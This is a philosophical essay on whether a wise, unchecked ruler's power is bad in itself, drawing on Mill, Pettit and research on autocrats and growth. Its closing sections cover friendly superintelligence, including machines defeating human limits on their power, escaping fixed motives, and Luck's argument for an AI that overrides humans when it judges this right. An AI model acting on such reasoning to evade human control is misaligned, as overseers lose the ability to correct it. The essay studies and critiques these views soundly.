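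Estlund's question is also separate from the objection to unchecked power. A hermit might send wise decrees from his cave and say that everyone must obey them. He cannot answer Estlund's question, but he has no power to infringe anyone's rights. A general who seizes power may admit that he has no right to rule, but he still has the power to infringe the editor's rights.

### Mill's passive people

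In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argues against the common saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot. He says such a ruler would have to be all-seeing as well as good, since she would need to know what officials were doing in every district and would have only twenty-four hours a day to find out. He grants for the sake of argument that such a ruler could exist, then asks what sort of people her subjects would become.

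Mill answers that they would be mentally passive. Few people think hard about questions on which their opinion will have no effect. A few scholars and officials would go on thinking, while everyone else turned to private comforts and amusements. Their moral capacities would shrink as well, because people stop caring about their country when they have nothing to do for it. Mill concludes that in a country "at all advanced in civilisation" a good despot does more harm than a bad one. He thinks Augustus's mild rule left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius.

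This reply is consequentialist. Later in the chapter, Mill compares active and passive types of character and asks which should predominate "for the general good of humanity". He complains that the despot produces the wrong type. This complaint would disappear if her subjects somehow stayed as lively and public-spirited as the citizens of a good republic, though she could still infringe their rights at will. If people in a democracy with excellent courts never thought about politics, Mill would have the same complaint about them, even though nobody had unchecked power over them.

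Mill offers little evidence that good despots make people passive. He relies on the decline of Greece and Rome and on generalisations about stagnant "Oriental" peoples, which reflect Victorian prejudice more than the effects of despotism. His claim is still plausible, and it gives consequentialists a reason to doubt that a ruler's wise decisions are the only results that matter.

The Regent does not quite fit Mill's description, because her subjects argue about politics in a free press. Mill also considers this kind of despot, and says that sooner or later most people will oppose one of her policies. If she gives way whenever this happens, she is really a constitutional monarch, and if she silences them, she is an ordinary despot. If she does neither, the conflict will grow until she gives in or loses her throne. But this last prediction assumes that the people can force her out. The Regent's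 subjects cannot, so she can let them complain indefinitely without giving in.

Mill adds that such people could never forget that they held their liberty "on sufferance" and were legally the slaves of an indulgent master. This sounds much like Price, but Mill may still be making a point about results, since he is describing what would be on people's minds. Beaumont (2019), in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, argues against Pettit that Mill did object to despotic power as such. Beaumont cites Mill's remark that people under any ancient power complain first of its oppressive use and only later of the power itself, as well as the sentence "The power itself is illegitimate" from *On Liberty*. In that sentence, however, Mill is denying that governments have any right to silence opinions, which is a claim about what they may do. Mill probably took the objection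 to unchecked power seriously, but he did not need it for his case against the good despot.

### How have autocrats done?

Autocrats have presided over some of the fastest economic growth on record, in countries such as Singapore, South Korea and China. The World Economic Forum's *Does democracy boost economic growth?* (2014) quotes the columnist Thomas Friedman, who wrote that a one-party state under "a reasonably enlightened group of people" can simply impose difficult but important policies.

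It is hard to tell whether the leaders deserve the credit, partly because leaders tend to lose power when the economy is doing badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of these deaths does not depend on the economy. They found 57 usable cases between 1945 and 2000 and compared growth in the five years before and after each death.

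Growth changed more after these deaths than it normally did. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader who is one standard deviation better than average (better than about five leaders in six) adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, or 2.1 points in an autocracy. They detected no effect in democracies. The effects were strongest in autocracies without political parties or legislatures.

This is good evidence that checks limit how much difference a leader makes, for better or worse. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao, in the years with data, and by 5.9 per cent a year afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel and then grew by 2.4 per cent a year. Averaged over all 57 leaders' deaths, growth hardly changed.

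Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, is more sceptical about the importance of individual autocrats. Growth rates vary much more among autocracies than among democracies, so most economic miracles and most disasters happen under autocrats. This does not mean that a given autocrat is likely to produce a miracle. Easterly also found that growth usually varied more within an autocrat's time in office than between autocrats. In one set of data, the estimated effects of different autocrats had a standard deviation of 3.29 percentage points, but when he simulated a world in which leaders made no difference, luck alone produced a figure of 2.94. In a smaller sample that followed the same countries throughout, the gap was much wider, at 6.52 against 3.46. Autocrats therefore seem to matter, though less than their reputations suggest.

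It is even harder to say which of them were good. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the contributions of 650 leaders to economic growth and could distinguish only about 45 of those contributions from zero. Autocrats were no more likely than democrats to be among the 45. The leader with the largest clearly positive effect was Seretse Khama of Botswana, who won contested elections. A country's average growth rate under a leader was nearly useless as a measure of the leader's contribution.

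Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, counted the autocrats who looked good or bad for economic growth in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. By their standard, chance alone would make 2.5 per cent look good and another 2.5 per cent look bad. They found that 3.3 per cent looked good, which could easily be luck, but 6.8 per cent looked bad, which luck would not easily explain. The apparently good autocrats had mostly inherited growth that began before they took power.

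Other economists compare whole systems of government. Dictatorships often collapse during recessions, so new democracies tend to start out poor, and a before-and-after comparison would be biased against them. To correct for this, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues control for each country's permanent characteristics and recent economic history in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019). They estimate that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 per cent in the long run. Acemoglu told MIT News that democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years, and that the full effect takes about 25.

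*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) extends this method by separating personalist autocracies, where one person or a small elite holds power, from institutionalised ones, where a body such as a ruling party or legislature constrains the leader. Between 1961 and 2010, average growth was 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones. An extra percentage point of growth each year for fifty years makes a country 64 per cent richer than it would otherwise have been.

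With the full set of controls, the results depend on how one classifies governments. Autocracies do worse than democracies under five of eight common measures of autocracy. Personalist autocracies did significantly worse than institutionalised ones in three of the seven combinations of measures that Blattman and colleagues tried. Institutionalised autocracies did not differ significantly from democracies in any of the seven. The evidence against personal rule is therefore only suggestive, but it counts against step 4 of the argument, at least for the rulers countries have actually had.

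It also weakens the most popular example of a benevolent dictator, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore. Blattman and colleagues cite Singapore under his People's Action Party as an institutionalised autocracy. If they are right, Lee's success is not evidence about rulers like the Regent, whom nobody can check.

### From the average autocrat to an ideal one

A defender of rule by the wise can fairly reply that this evidence doesn't count against their view. Mao and Machel were not wise and good, and the average of a group of mostly bad rulers doesn't show how an ideal one would do. Growth rates also don't measure everything that a good ruler would care about. Rizio and Skali point out that their data cannot distinguish a benevolent autocrat from a selfish one who profits from growth.

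But some likely causes of bad results under personal rule do not depend on bad intentions. Blattman and colleagues mention that subordinates may hide bad news from a dictator for fear of punishment. A gentle ruler would suffer less from this, but officials who want promotion may still tell her what they think she wants to hear. Investors may also distrust her, as lenders distrusted the Stuart kings. So an ideal ruler needs to be well informed and widely trusted as well as wise and good.

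There may also be less for her to know than Plato thought. Kleinfeld (2014), in *Benevolent Dictatorship Is Never the Answer*, argues that politics is mostly about competing values. An engineer can say how to fill a pothole, but engineering doesn't settle whose potholes the city should fill first. A consequentialist could answer that some ways of settling such disputes are better than others, and that a wise ruler would know which. If Kleinfeld is right, though, the ruler is often just choosing one group's priorities over another's, and her expertise gives her no special claim to choose.

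Kleinfeld recommends asking which system prevents the worst rule instead of who could rule best, which is close to Hume's advice about knaves. The research on growth supports this approach. If economists with decades of data cannot tell which leaders were good for growth, a country is unlikely to pick a perfect ruler in advance. Plato makes much the same point in his remark about the bees.

These are reasons to keep checks on any ruler a country is likely to get. They do not apply to the Regent if she is as wise, well informed and trusted as the argument requires and her subjects have not become passive. A consequentialist who still wants to object to her has to show that her power is bad even if she never uses it.

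## Can someone who judges by results count unused power as a cost?

A consequentialist can object to the Regent's unused power by counting it among the results. Consequentialists compare whole states of affairs, which include more than later effects such as prosperity or fear. A country where one woman can close any newspaper differs from one where nobody can, even if she never uses that power and it has no later effects. Consequentialists may count her having the power as bad in itself, just as most of them count pain as bad in itself.

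Pettit judges by results and counts even unused power as bad. His *Sommario per punti* (2000), a summary for the Italian edition of *Republicanism*, describes the republican tradition as fundamentally consequentialist. He compares non-domination to immunity from a disease. Being immune consists in having antibodies in the blood, and is not a later effect of having them. Similarly, once a court can overrule the Regent and the army will obey the court, her subjects are less dominated, even if nobody ever brings a case. So people can accept premise 3 whether they think mainly in terms of rights or of consequences.

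### Promoting and honouring

Philosophers distinguish between honouring a value and promoting it. Someone who honours honesty never lies, while someone who promotes it tries to bring about as much honesty as possible and will tell one lie if it prevents ten. Likewise, someone who honours non-domination never puts anyone under unchecked power, but someone who promotes it might do so to free more people from other masters. Pettit thinks the state should promote non-domination, and in *Republicanism* he accepted that this might sometimes require the state to dominate people.

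His theory therefore counts the Regent's power against her but doesn't guarantee that she should lose it. Suppose she replaced forty warlords who each had unchecked power over a district and used it constantly. Someone who wants to promote non-domination could welcome her, at least until something better became possible.

Pettit (2017) defends this approach in *Political realism meets civic republicanism* by criticising John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) sets out principles for a society in which everyone complies with them. Pettit objects that Rawls gives no guidance for cases where many people don't comply. If justice is a target, we can rank imperfect regimes by how close they are likely to come to it.

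This is a good reason to want a ranking, but a weaker reason to reject constraints. Someone who thinks nobody may hold unchecked power can still identify who holds it in an imperfect country and tell them to give it up. She has difficulty only when every available regime breaks the constraint.

### Welfare of 100 or 90

Suppose that average welfare is 100 under the Regent and would be 90 under a constitution. These figures already allow for the risk of abuse and for any fear, flattery or passivity that her position causes. Let *K* again be whatever is objectionable about being in her power even if she never uses it, now measured in points of welfare per person. If the constitution would end domination completely, it is better overall when

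90 > 100 − *K*, that is, when *K* > 10.

If Simpson is right that no constitution ends domination completely, *K* has to be higher. For example, if the remaining domination takes 4 points from each citizen, *K* would have to exceed 14.

Ten points is a lot. If zero on the scale means a life no better than no life at all, losing ten points out of 100 is like living 72 years instead of 80 at the same quality. What could justify giving so much weight to a power that nobody uses?

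Pettit lists three benefits of pursuing non-domination: people are less insecure, they have less need to defer strategically to the powerful, and they are not anyone's social inferiors. But insecurity and the strain of deferring make people's lives worse, so the figures of 100 and 90 already include them, and we should not count them twice. Inferiority could matter apart from its effect on welfare, but then equality would explain much of why it matters.

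We might instead ask the Regent's subjects how much welfare they would give up to be free of her power. If they would accept a fall from 100 to 95 but no further, *K* is 5 and she stays. But their answers would be hard to interpret. Some would give up welfare to protect themselves from abuse, however firmly we told them there was no danger. Others might be so used to her that they would give up nothing, like the prisoner who learns to like her cell.

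A third method is to work backwards from judgements about cases. A reader who would choose the constitution at 90 but not at 80 gives *K* a value between 10 and 20. She can't cite this value as evidence that the constitution is better at 90, since she derived it from that judgement. But it commits her to similar judgements elsewhere. If she would pay only a day's wages to recover her front-door key from a perfectly trustworthy neighbour, she should ask why escaping the Regent's power is worth a tenth of her welfare. She can answer that the Regent has power over much more than a house, but a tenth still seems high.

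Even a small *K* can reverse the ranking. If welfare were 91 under the Regent and 90 under the constitution, a *K* of 2 would be enough.

### Freeing a million people

Suppose a country has ten million adults. Under its elected government, a million of them have abusive spouses or employers, and the law does nothing to stop the abuse. The Regent takes over, introduces divorce, legalises unions and enforces the new laws. No elected government there would have done this. Nobody is at the mercy of a spouse or employer any more, but all ten million adults are now at the mercy of the Regent.

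Pettit would rank the two regimes by how many people are likely to enjoy non-domination, and with what intensity and extent. He says domination is more intense when the dominator can interfere more severely, easily and arbitrarily, and more extensive when it affects a wider range of choices. The Regent does worse on all these measures. She has power over ten times as many people, and she could do worse things to them, with less trouble, in every part of life. For total domination to be lower under her, being in the power of an abusive husband would have to count more than ten times as heavily as being in hers. Intensity and extent give no reason to weight it that heavily, because they measure what a dominator could do, whether or not he does it.

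Many readers will think this ranking leaves out the most important fact, which is that the spouses and employers were using their power and the Regent is not. To include it, we have to count the abuse as well as the domination. Suppose that being in the Regent's power costs each person 2 points and being in a spouse's or employer's power costs 1, and that the abuse itself costs each victim *a* points. Leaving aside other differences, the total cost is

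- under the elected government, 1 million × (1 + *a*);
- under the Regent, 10 million × 2, or 20 million.

The Regent's rule is better if *a* is more than 19. Regular violence or humiliation plausibly takes that much from a person's life.

But suppose *K* is 10, roughly the value that would reverse the ranking in the first example, and being in a spouse's or employer's power is half as bad. Then the Regent's rule is better only if *a* is more than 95, which means the abuse would have to make an average life worse than no life at all. So anyone who gives unused power enough weight to reject the Regent in the first example should be willing to leave a million people with their abusers in the second. That is a strong reason to give unused power less weight, at least for people willing to add up harms in this way.

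Pettit has since become doubtful about measuring freedom by adding up choices, because domination varies in so many ways. He now asks who has the equal status of a free person. Nobody has this status under the Regent, while perhaps nine million people have it under the elected government.

This avoids the arithmetic, but it seems to give no credit for ending the abuse, since the million victims were not free persons before and are not now. It is also unclear whether the other nine million were free persons. Pettit cites Cicero's view that liberty is not liberty unless it is equal throughout. If so, nobody is free under either regime, and the two are tied. Pettit allows non-interference to help us choose between regimes that do equally well or badly by republican standards, and here it would favour the Regent.

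He could fairly object that nobody should have to choose between these two regimes. Many elected legislatures have legalised divorce and unions, so neither requires an unchecked ruler. The best way to promote non-domination is to pass these laws under a constitution. The wives would also be more secure than under the Regent, who could repeal her divorce law tomorrow.

### A right that nobody may trade

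Other republicans think people are owed non-domination. Swan (2003), in *Three Concepts of Political Liberty*, defends a form of republicanism in which people have a right to protection from domination. McBride (2015), in *Freedom as non-domination*, suggests that separating non-domination from Pettit's consequentialism may make it easier to fit into a larger theory of equality and justice. So one can accept Pettit's account of what domination is while denying, as Kantians do, that anyone may trade one person's freedom from domination for another's.

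This fits the newspaper editor's complaint well. She objects to her own position, and telling her that the total amount of domination has fallen doesn't answer that objection. If she has a right that nobody may trade, the Regent can't justify holding power over her by pointing to the wives the Regent has freed.

But if people have a right to protection, the wives have it too. The elected government violated their right by leaving them in their husbands' power, and the Regent violates everyone's. Both regimes violate the right, and it gives us no way to rank them, which is the difficulty Pettit found in Rawls. A state whose marriage law gives husbands power over their wives does more than fail to protect the wives, because it helped to put them in that position. This weakens the reply that the Regent is worse because dominating people is worse than failing to protect them.

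An absolute right is even harder to defend when the alternative to the Regent's rule is a disaster. Suppose civil war would kill 200,000 people if she gave up her power. She would still have to give it up, and very few people would accept that.

Pettit says that people are likely to be concerned about domination when they are not facing famine, pestilence or total chaos, and he calls such concerns "something of a luxury". This describes what people have the time and energy to worry about. It can still matter that a starving man has a master, even if he has stopped caring who it is. Pettit also observes that hungry or homeless people may have to depend on charitable or exploitative offers. Famines, like civil wars, therefore leave some people under the power of others. So someone who wants to promote non-domination may prefer the Regent to a famine even without counting the deaths.

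Defenders of the right can avoid the absolute view by adding a threshold. The right then outweighs ordinary gains but is overridden when respecting it would be catastrophic. If the threshold were 30 points of welfare, the Regent's advantage of 10 would not justify her rule, but an advantage of 40 would.

This differs from giving domination a heavy weight. Below the threshold, nobody may put the editor under unchecked power, even to reduce the total amount of domination. Above it, she still has a claim that the Regent take no more power than the emergency requires and give it back afterwards.

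It is hard to say where the threshold should be. If 10,000 deaths are enough to justify unchecked rule and 9,999 are not, then a single death determines whether such rule is permissible. A blurred boundary would make the jump less abrupt, but we would still have to say roughly where it lies, which is about as difficult as choosing a value for *K*.

A threshold also gives rulers a reason to keep the alternatives to their rule terrible. The Regent has spent thirty years appointing every judge and commanding the army herself, and may have let nobody else learn to govern. If her departure would now lead to war, that is partly her doing. She may be justified in staying this year and still be to blame for making her stay necessary.

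### A firm rule against unchecked rulers

A consequentialist who thinks that *K* is zero can still oppose unchecked rule, because people are bad at judging who is wise. Suppose a country gives unchecked power to anyone who seems wise and good enough. If people have judged her correctly, welfare is 100, and if they have not, it is 40. Under a constitution it is 90. If *q* is the chance that they have judged correctly, trusting her is better only when

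100*q* + 40(1 − *q*) > 90, that is, when *q* > 5/6.

So they would have to be right about more than five out of every six rulers, and research on leaders and economic growth gives little reason to think they could be.

Power may also change the ruler after people choose her. In his Italian summary, Pettit says that most people are not corrupt but may become so when strongly tempted. He distinguishes two defences. Sanctions punish or reward what people do, and filters select suitable people or options. A country that picks a wise ruler and leaves her unchecked relies only on a filter.

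A rule against unchecked rulers can work better without an exception for good ones, because the people applying the exception would be the same people who misjudge rulers. Refusing a ruler who would have governed well loses 10 points, while trusting one who governs badly loses 50. So people do better without the exception if they are wrong about more than one in six of the rulers they would trust. Arneson and Mill could both accept this argument.

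Pettit has a related argument for making non-domination the state's main goal. He calls non-domination a "gateway good" because a society whose institutions guard against domination will generally also have goods such as medical and judicial security, respect in the workplace and a functioning economy. The argument rests on what usually happens, and the Regent's subjects already have most of these goods, so it gives them little reason to object to her.

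The case for a firm rule supports the courts and elections that republicans want, but it does not support premise 3. According to that case, unchecked power is dangerous because people choose the wrong rulers, and is not bad in itself. If some test of character raised *q* to 99 per cent, trusting a ruler who passed would yield 99.4 on average, and the case for the rule would fail. But Pettit would want checks even on angels, and he treats guarding against corruption as an additional task.

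Someone who relies only on the rule also has to explain why her country should apply it to the Regent, who is by assumption an exception. The best answer is that people who feel certain about a ruler are often wrong. That is an excellent reason for caution in politics, but it makes the objection depend on risk again.

### Bad, wrong and acceptable

Three questions about the Regent are easy to confuse: whether her unchecked power is bad, whether she is wrong to hold it, and whether her subjects should accept it.

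Whether unused power is bad is a question about the state of the country. Pettit's 2026 paper suggests that domination of a choice may always be bad to some degree, which still allows other things to outweigh it. Premise 3 requires little more than this. It could be true even if the Regent were the best ruler available and had never done anything wrong.

Whether the Regent is wrong to hold her power depends on what else she could do. Pettit says that a complaint about domination doesn't always have an offender. Sometimes we can address it only to a bystander who can put things right, and he warns against turning every complaint into an accusation. If the Regent inherited her position as a child, she did nothing wrong by acquiring it, but her subjects can blame her if she can now give it up safely and does not.

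Good results would not necessarily entitle the Regent to stay in power. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit compares theories that base a state's legitimacy on its benefits, on merit, or on the requirement that the state not dominate the people by imposing its will on them. He prefers the third kind, and the Regent's rule cannot meet that requirement, however large its benefits.

Whether a benevolent dictator's subjects should accept her power depends on their own options. Suppose she could safely hand over to an elected assembly but refuses, and a revolt would kill 50,000 people. She is wrong to stay, but her subjects may be right not to revolt. Now suppose she stays only because an election would start a civil war. She does nothing wrong by staying, and her subjects have good reason to put up with her. If foreign peacekeepers later made an election safe, her subjects should demand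 one, and she would be wrong to refuse.

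## What if the ruler could never will a wrong?

The Regent has never infringed a right, but she could decide to infringe one tomorrow. Suppose instead that her character made it impossible for her to will a wrong, and that all her subjects knew this. This perfect Regent is the hardest case for the objection, because premise 1 is that the ruler can infringe any citizen's rights at will, and it is no longer clear that she can. Price thought that subjection to God was complete freedom because God cannot oppress anyone. If he was right, the subjects of a ruler with the same inability should be free too.

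### Would if she chose, or could choose?

The word "can" is ambiguous here. In one sense, a person can do whatever she would succeed in doing if she decided to. The perfect Regent can close a newspaper in this sense, since her soldiers would obey the order. In a stricter sense, a person must also be able to make the decision, so the Regent can't close the newspaper, because she could never will a wrong. Similarly, a loving father at an open window is physically able to drop his baby, but if a stranger dared him to, he could truthfully say that he can't.

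For ordinary rulers both senses give the same answer, because anyone's will might change. Republicans therefore rarely say which sense they mean, and their definitions support both. For Pettit, an agent dominates people if it could interfere with them were it to want to, which seems to include the perfect Regent. But Lovett and Pettit ask for protection across *possible* variations in what the powerful agent prefers. If the perfect Regent cannot come to prefer a wrong, her subjects are safe from wrongs in every possible variation, even without a court.

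There is a good reason to count only what a ruler could decide to do as within her power. Republicans complain that people under a kind master do as they like only with his permission. But nobody can give permission that she is unable to refuse. Farmers need the sun to grow wheat, but they don't need its permission, because it cannot decide to stop shining. If the perfect Regent cannot decide to silence the editor, the editor does not need her permission to publish. Pettit also holds that a ruler who is unaware of one of her powers does not yet have it. It would be odd if ignorance removed a power but an inability to will its use did not.

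### Phobias and virtues

Republicans normally insist on an external constraint, but Simpson reports that Pettit accepted one exception in a 2008 essay, where he allowed that an internal check can remove domination if it is disabling, "as a phobia is". Suppose the ordinary Regent can close newspapers only by telephoning the garrison, and she has a phobia of telephones. If she came to hate the editor and decided to close the paper, she would pick up the receiver and freeze. Her phobia is internal, but it protects the editor from her hostility about as well as a broken telephone line would.

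Ordinary goodness, by contrast, protects the editor only by keeping the Regent from becoming hostile, so it doesn't help if she becomes hostile anyway. Pettit, quoted by Simpson, says that someone who thinks it wrong to interfere may still come to prefer it, through weakness of will, malice or "a will for evil".

Some people's goodness is more like a phobia, in that it can stop them from doing what they have decided to do. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a mother who decides, after careful thought, to give up her child for adoption, but finds when the moment comes that she can't. The Regent's conscience would be like this if she were unable to sign an unjust order even after deciding to. It would then be hard to explain why a phobia of telephones makes the editor freer but a conscience like this does not.

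The perfect Regent's goodness stops her even earlier, before she makes the decision. It would not protect the editor if the Regent became hostile, but she cannot become hostile, so Pettit's reason for distrusting conscience does not apply to her. Perfect virtue therefore seems to be a disabling limit. But no human being is perfectly virtuous, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that a ruler was.

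*Revising republican liberty* raises a related difficulty by comparing a gentle giant, who has no interest in hurting anyone, with a criminal whom the law deters. It argues that republicans cannot both define unfreedom by the mere capacity to interfere and claim that deterrence promotes freedom. A deterred burglar can still break into a house but no longer wants to. If that is enough to make householders free, the giant's lack of interest in hurting them should be enough too.

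Pettit's answer is that a penalty replaces an option with a worse one. The burglar can now burgle only at the risk of prison, while the giant can still hurt people without being punished. This reply is fair if the giant might one day stop being gentle. If he could never stop, his neighbours would be better protected from him than from the burglar, who may always decide that burglary is worth the risk of prison.

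### A ruler who can do no wrong still rules

The objection may still apply to the perfect Regent, because she cannot will a *wrong* but can infringe a right when doing so is justified. For example, she could confine a healthy family during an epidemic if that were justified, and the family would have nobody to appeal to.

She could also make mistakes. A ruler with a perfect will but ordinary knowledge might confine the family because she had misread the figures, and nobody could overrule her. To rule this out, we must also suppose that she knows everything relevant. Then she infringes rights only when the facts justify it, which is very different from infringing them at will.

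Even a ruler who could neither will a wrong nor make a mistake would have a great deal of discretion, because morality leaves many questions open. It is not wrong to make everyone drive on the left, or on the right, and there may be several equally just ways to tax people or divide up land. The perfect Regent decides all of this as she pleases. Pettit distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference, meaning an unchecked one, from a power of arbitrary interference, which suggests that the interference itself would be bad. The perfect Regent has the first kind of power even though she cannot interfere badly, because nobody checks her.

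The perfect Regent's inability to will a wrong frees her subjects only from her power to wrong them. In everything else, they still live under one woman's will. Kantians would object to her almost as much as to the ordinary Regent, since she still makes law alone. Kolodny could still say that she ranks above all her subjects.

The perfect Regent cannot will a wrong. So if Kantians are right that it is wrong to hold such a position when one could safely give it up, she would already have given it up if she safely could. If she is still in office, either she has no safe way to leave or staying is not wrong.

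### Sparrow on friendly machines

Nobody can give a human ruler a perfect character, but engineers might be able to choose a machine's character, so philosophers have applied the objection to artificial intelligence. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, said that if computers ever took control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it and might, with luck, become their pets. Many researchers have since worked on the Friendly AI problem of how to ensure that a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than humans at nearly everything, would care about human interests.

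The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that making AI friendly would not save human freedom. He compares humans under such an AI to the pets of kind owners, which run about only because their owners let them. He says explicitly that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and he takes his argument from Pettit's earlier work.

Sparrow considers a machine that asks people what they want and then does it. He replies that citizens are free only if their government listens to them and they can stop it when its reasons fail to convince them, overthrowing it as a last resort. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that such a machine could defeat any attempt to limit its power, in which case people could not stop it even if it listened to them.

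He then considers a machine that wants to serve humanity from the moment it exists and never wants to change. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he thinks the machine would still dominate us, because "if it wanted to 'eat' us, it could". He says that preserving human freedom would require the machine to be *unable* to act against human interests, presumably because it was designed so that it could never want to.

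Sparrow concedes that a machine that could not act against our interests would leave us free. He thereby accepts that domination depends on what a ruler could decide to do. By the test "if it wanted to, it could", even a machine that cannot want to eat us would dominate us, because it would succeed if it wanted to. But he concedes too much, because a machine that cannot act against our interests could still override our choices for our own good, for example by banning mountaineering. By his own account, a dictator who interferes only in people's interests still takes away their freedom. To leave us free, the machine would have to be unable to want to interfere with the basic liberties at all, even to help us.

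Sparrow doubts that anyone could build a machine with such limits on what it can desire. A superintelligence might escape them, and fixing its motives permanently would be dangerous if its idea of our interests differed from our own. He also doubts that a machine with these limits would be an agent, or genuinely intelligent.

The doubt about agency is the weakest of these. Luck (2024) points out in *Freedom, AI and God* that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are agents. Luck accepts that a machine might lack so many desires that we could reasonably question its agency, but notes that people who believe in a perfectly good God usually think God is an agent despite being unable to want anything immoral or irrational. Such a machine could also easily meet Pettit's own standard, under which a system is an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal in varying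 circumstances, guided by its representations of them.

Doubting that a machine with fixed desires is an agent would not help Sparrow's argument, because in Pettit's theory only agents dominate people. If the machine is not an agent, it could still harm people, as a dam can if it fails, but it could not dominate them. The people exposed to that harm would still want to know who controls the machine.

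### Should we want a good God to exist?

Morgan Luck's main reply to Sparrow is that his argument proves too much. Put simply, the argument is that we should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us, and a friendly superintelligence would dominate us. Luck replaces the machine with God:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
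3. A good God would dominate us.
4. So we should not want a good God to exist.

Luck takes his idea of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who describes an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free agent. This agent always does what is best, because it knows what is best and no irrational influence affects it. Such a God is the perfect Regent without human limitations. Luck finds that all of Sparrow's reasons apply to God. God's goodness gives us no control over what God does, we could not overthrow God, and we could not look God in the eye as equals. So anyone who would like there to be a God, whether or not they believe in one, has to reject part of Sparrow's argument.

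Price would have rejected step 3, since he denied that God can oppress anyone. Modern republicans can only partly adopt that answer, because God could still flood a valley for an excellent reason without consulting the people who live there, and Pettit would call that uncontrolled interference.

Step 2 is easier to reject. People can dislike having a master and still want God to exist for the sake of everything else, such as perfect justice or life after death. Having a master would then be a drawback of a very good arrangement. Premise 3 of the objection to the Regent is likewise only that unchecked power is a drawback. Luck's comparison is therefore a problem for Sparrow's conclusion that we should not want friendly superintelligence, but not for premise 3.

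Luck also suggests that Pettit may have been sympathetic to rulers of this kind. In *Republicanism*, Pettit worried that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the regime he recommended. But that regime consists largely of checks on power, and Pettit was wondering whether human beings were good enough to keep them working. He did not suggest that better beings could do without them.

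### Two futures and optimal freedom

Luck himself rejects step 1 and defends this with two imaginary futures. In both, humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and uses it to transform human life. Despite the machine's efforts, people become decadent and fearful and plan to attack every alien civilisation that has or might soon have a superintelligence. In the first future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves all other sentient life. In the second, the machine can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack.

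The second future is clearly better, although the machine in it dominates humanity. Luck concludes that we should want optimal rather than maximal freedom, meaning as much freedom as we can have while leaving room for a dominator that interferes only when it is right to. He thinks such a dominator would allow some bad behavior. It would not stop a parent from scolding a child a little too harshly, because the parent's freedom matters more, but it would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette.

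The two futures illustrate a problem with trying to make a superintelligence safe by limiting what it can want. The more completely its design rules out interfering with people, the less it can do to stop them from committing an atrocity.

But they do not show that we should accept a machine with unlimited power. Destroying other civilisations is not a basic liberty, because not everyone can exercise it at once. A machine that could stop unprovoked attacks and do nothing else would have saved the aliens without gaining power over anybody's speech, work or religion. It may be impossible to limit a superintelligence in this way, but that is a practical problem. Luck's example gives no reason to prefer unlimited power if the limits would hold.

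People might also authorise the machine in advance. Simpson describes one of Pettit's examples, in which a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and tells her to return it only after a day's notice. When she makes him wait, she interferes with him but does not dominate him, because she is following his instructions. Humanity could similarly instruct the machine to delay any attack for fifty years. This would not stop a people still determined to attack after fifty years, or one that never gave the instruction, so Luck's second future still has an advantage.

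Luck's conclusion also goes further than his example supports. He claims that if friendly superintelligence is bad, this is not because it reduces our freedom, provided that the right sort of agent reduces it. The two futures show that preventing an atrocity is worth losing some freedom. To show that losing this freedom is not bad at all, he would need to compare two futures in which people never plan an atrocity, one with an unchecked machine and one without. His claim implies that those futures are equally good, so readers who prefer the one without the machine disagree with him and think that *K*, the badness of unused power, is greater than zero.

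### Parents and children

Luck supports his proposal with a more familiar example. In a 2021 article, the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents have to dominate their children to some extent. To prevent this entirely, we would have to make it impossible for parents ever to use their power with impunity in ways that do not serve their children's interests. Somebody would have to watch every bedtime and meal. Gheaus thinks this would deprive children of adequate care, which includes intimacy with the people who raise them, and that such care is more important than freedom from domination. She therefore recommends the least dominating way of raising children that still gives them this care.

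The example shows that unchecked power over another person is sometimes acceptable, and that we don't always have to be suspicious of the person who holds it. It also fits premise 3, because Gheaus would not ask for the *least* dominating arrangement if she thought domination by a loving parent was harmless.

The argument does not extend far beyond children. Young children cannot yet run their own lives, and Luck agrees that this may justify benevolent domination of them but not of adults. Parents' power also shrinks as children grow up, and in most countries a court can remove a child from a dangerous home. The Regent's subjects are adults, she has governed them for thirty years and shows no sign of stopping, and no court can remove them from her care. Gheaus's reason does not apply to her either, because she has no intimate relationship with her several million subjects that an independent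 judge could spoil.

A superintelligence's greater ability would not give it a parent's authority over adults. Children are under their parents' authority because they can't yet manage their own affairs, and adults do not lose that ability when something cleverer comes along. A professor of economics may manage money far better than her neighbours, but that doesn't make her their guardian. Luck mentions the argument that adults are like children compared with a superintelligence but does not make it, which seems wise.

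### Who controls the machine?

If people cannot rely on a superintelligence's character, they need some way to check its power. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that the usual republican remedies may not work. When an institution dominates people, republicans propose to restructure its oversight, narrow its mandate or replace its officials. These remedies assume that people can monitor the institution, understand what it is doing and overrule it. If the machine dominates people because it is so much more capable than they are, redesigning its office will not remove the cause. The paper concludes that republicans need new theory to explain what it would mean to contest such a machine's decisions.

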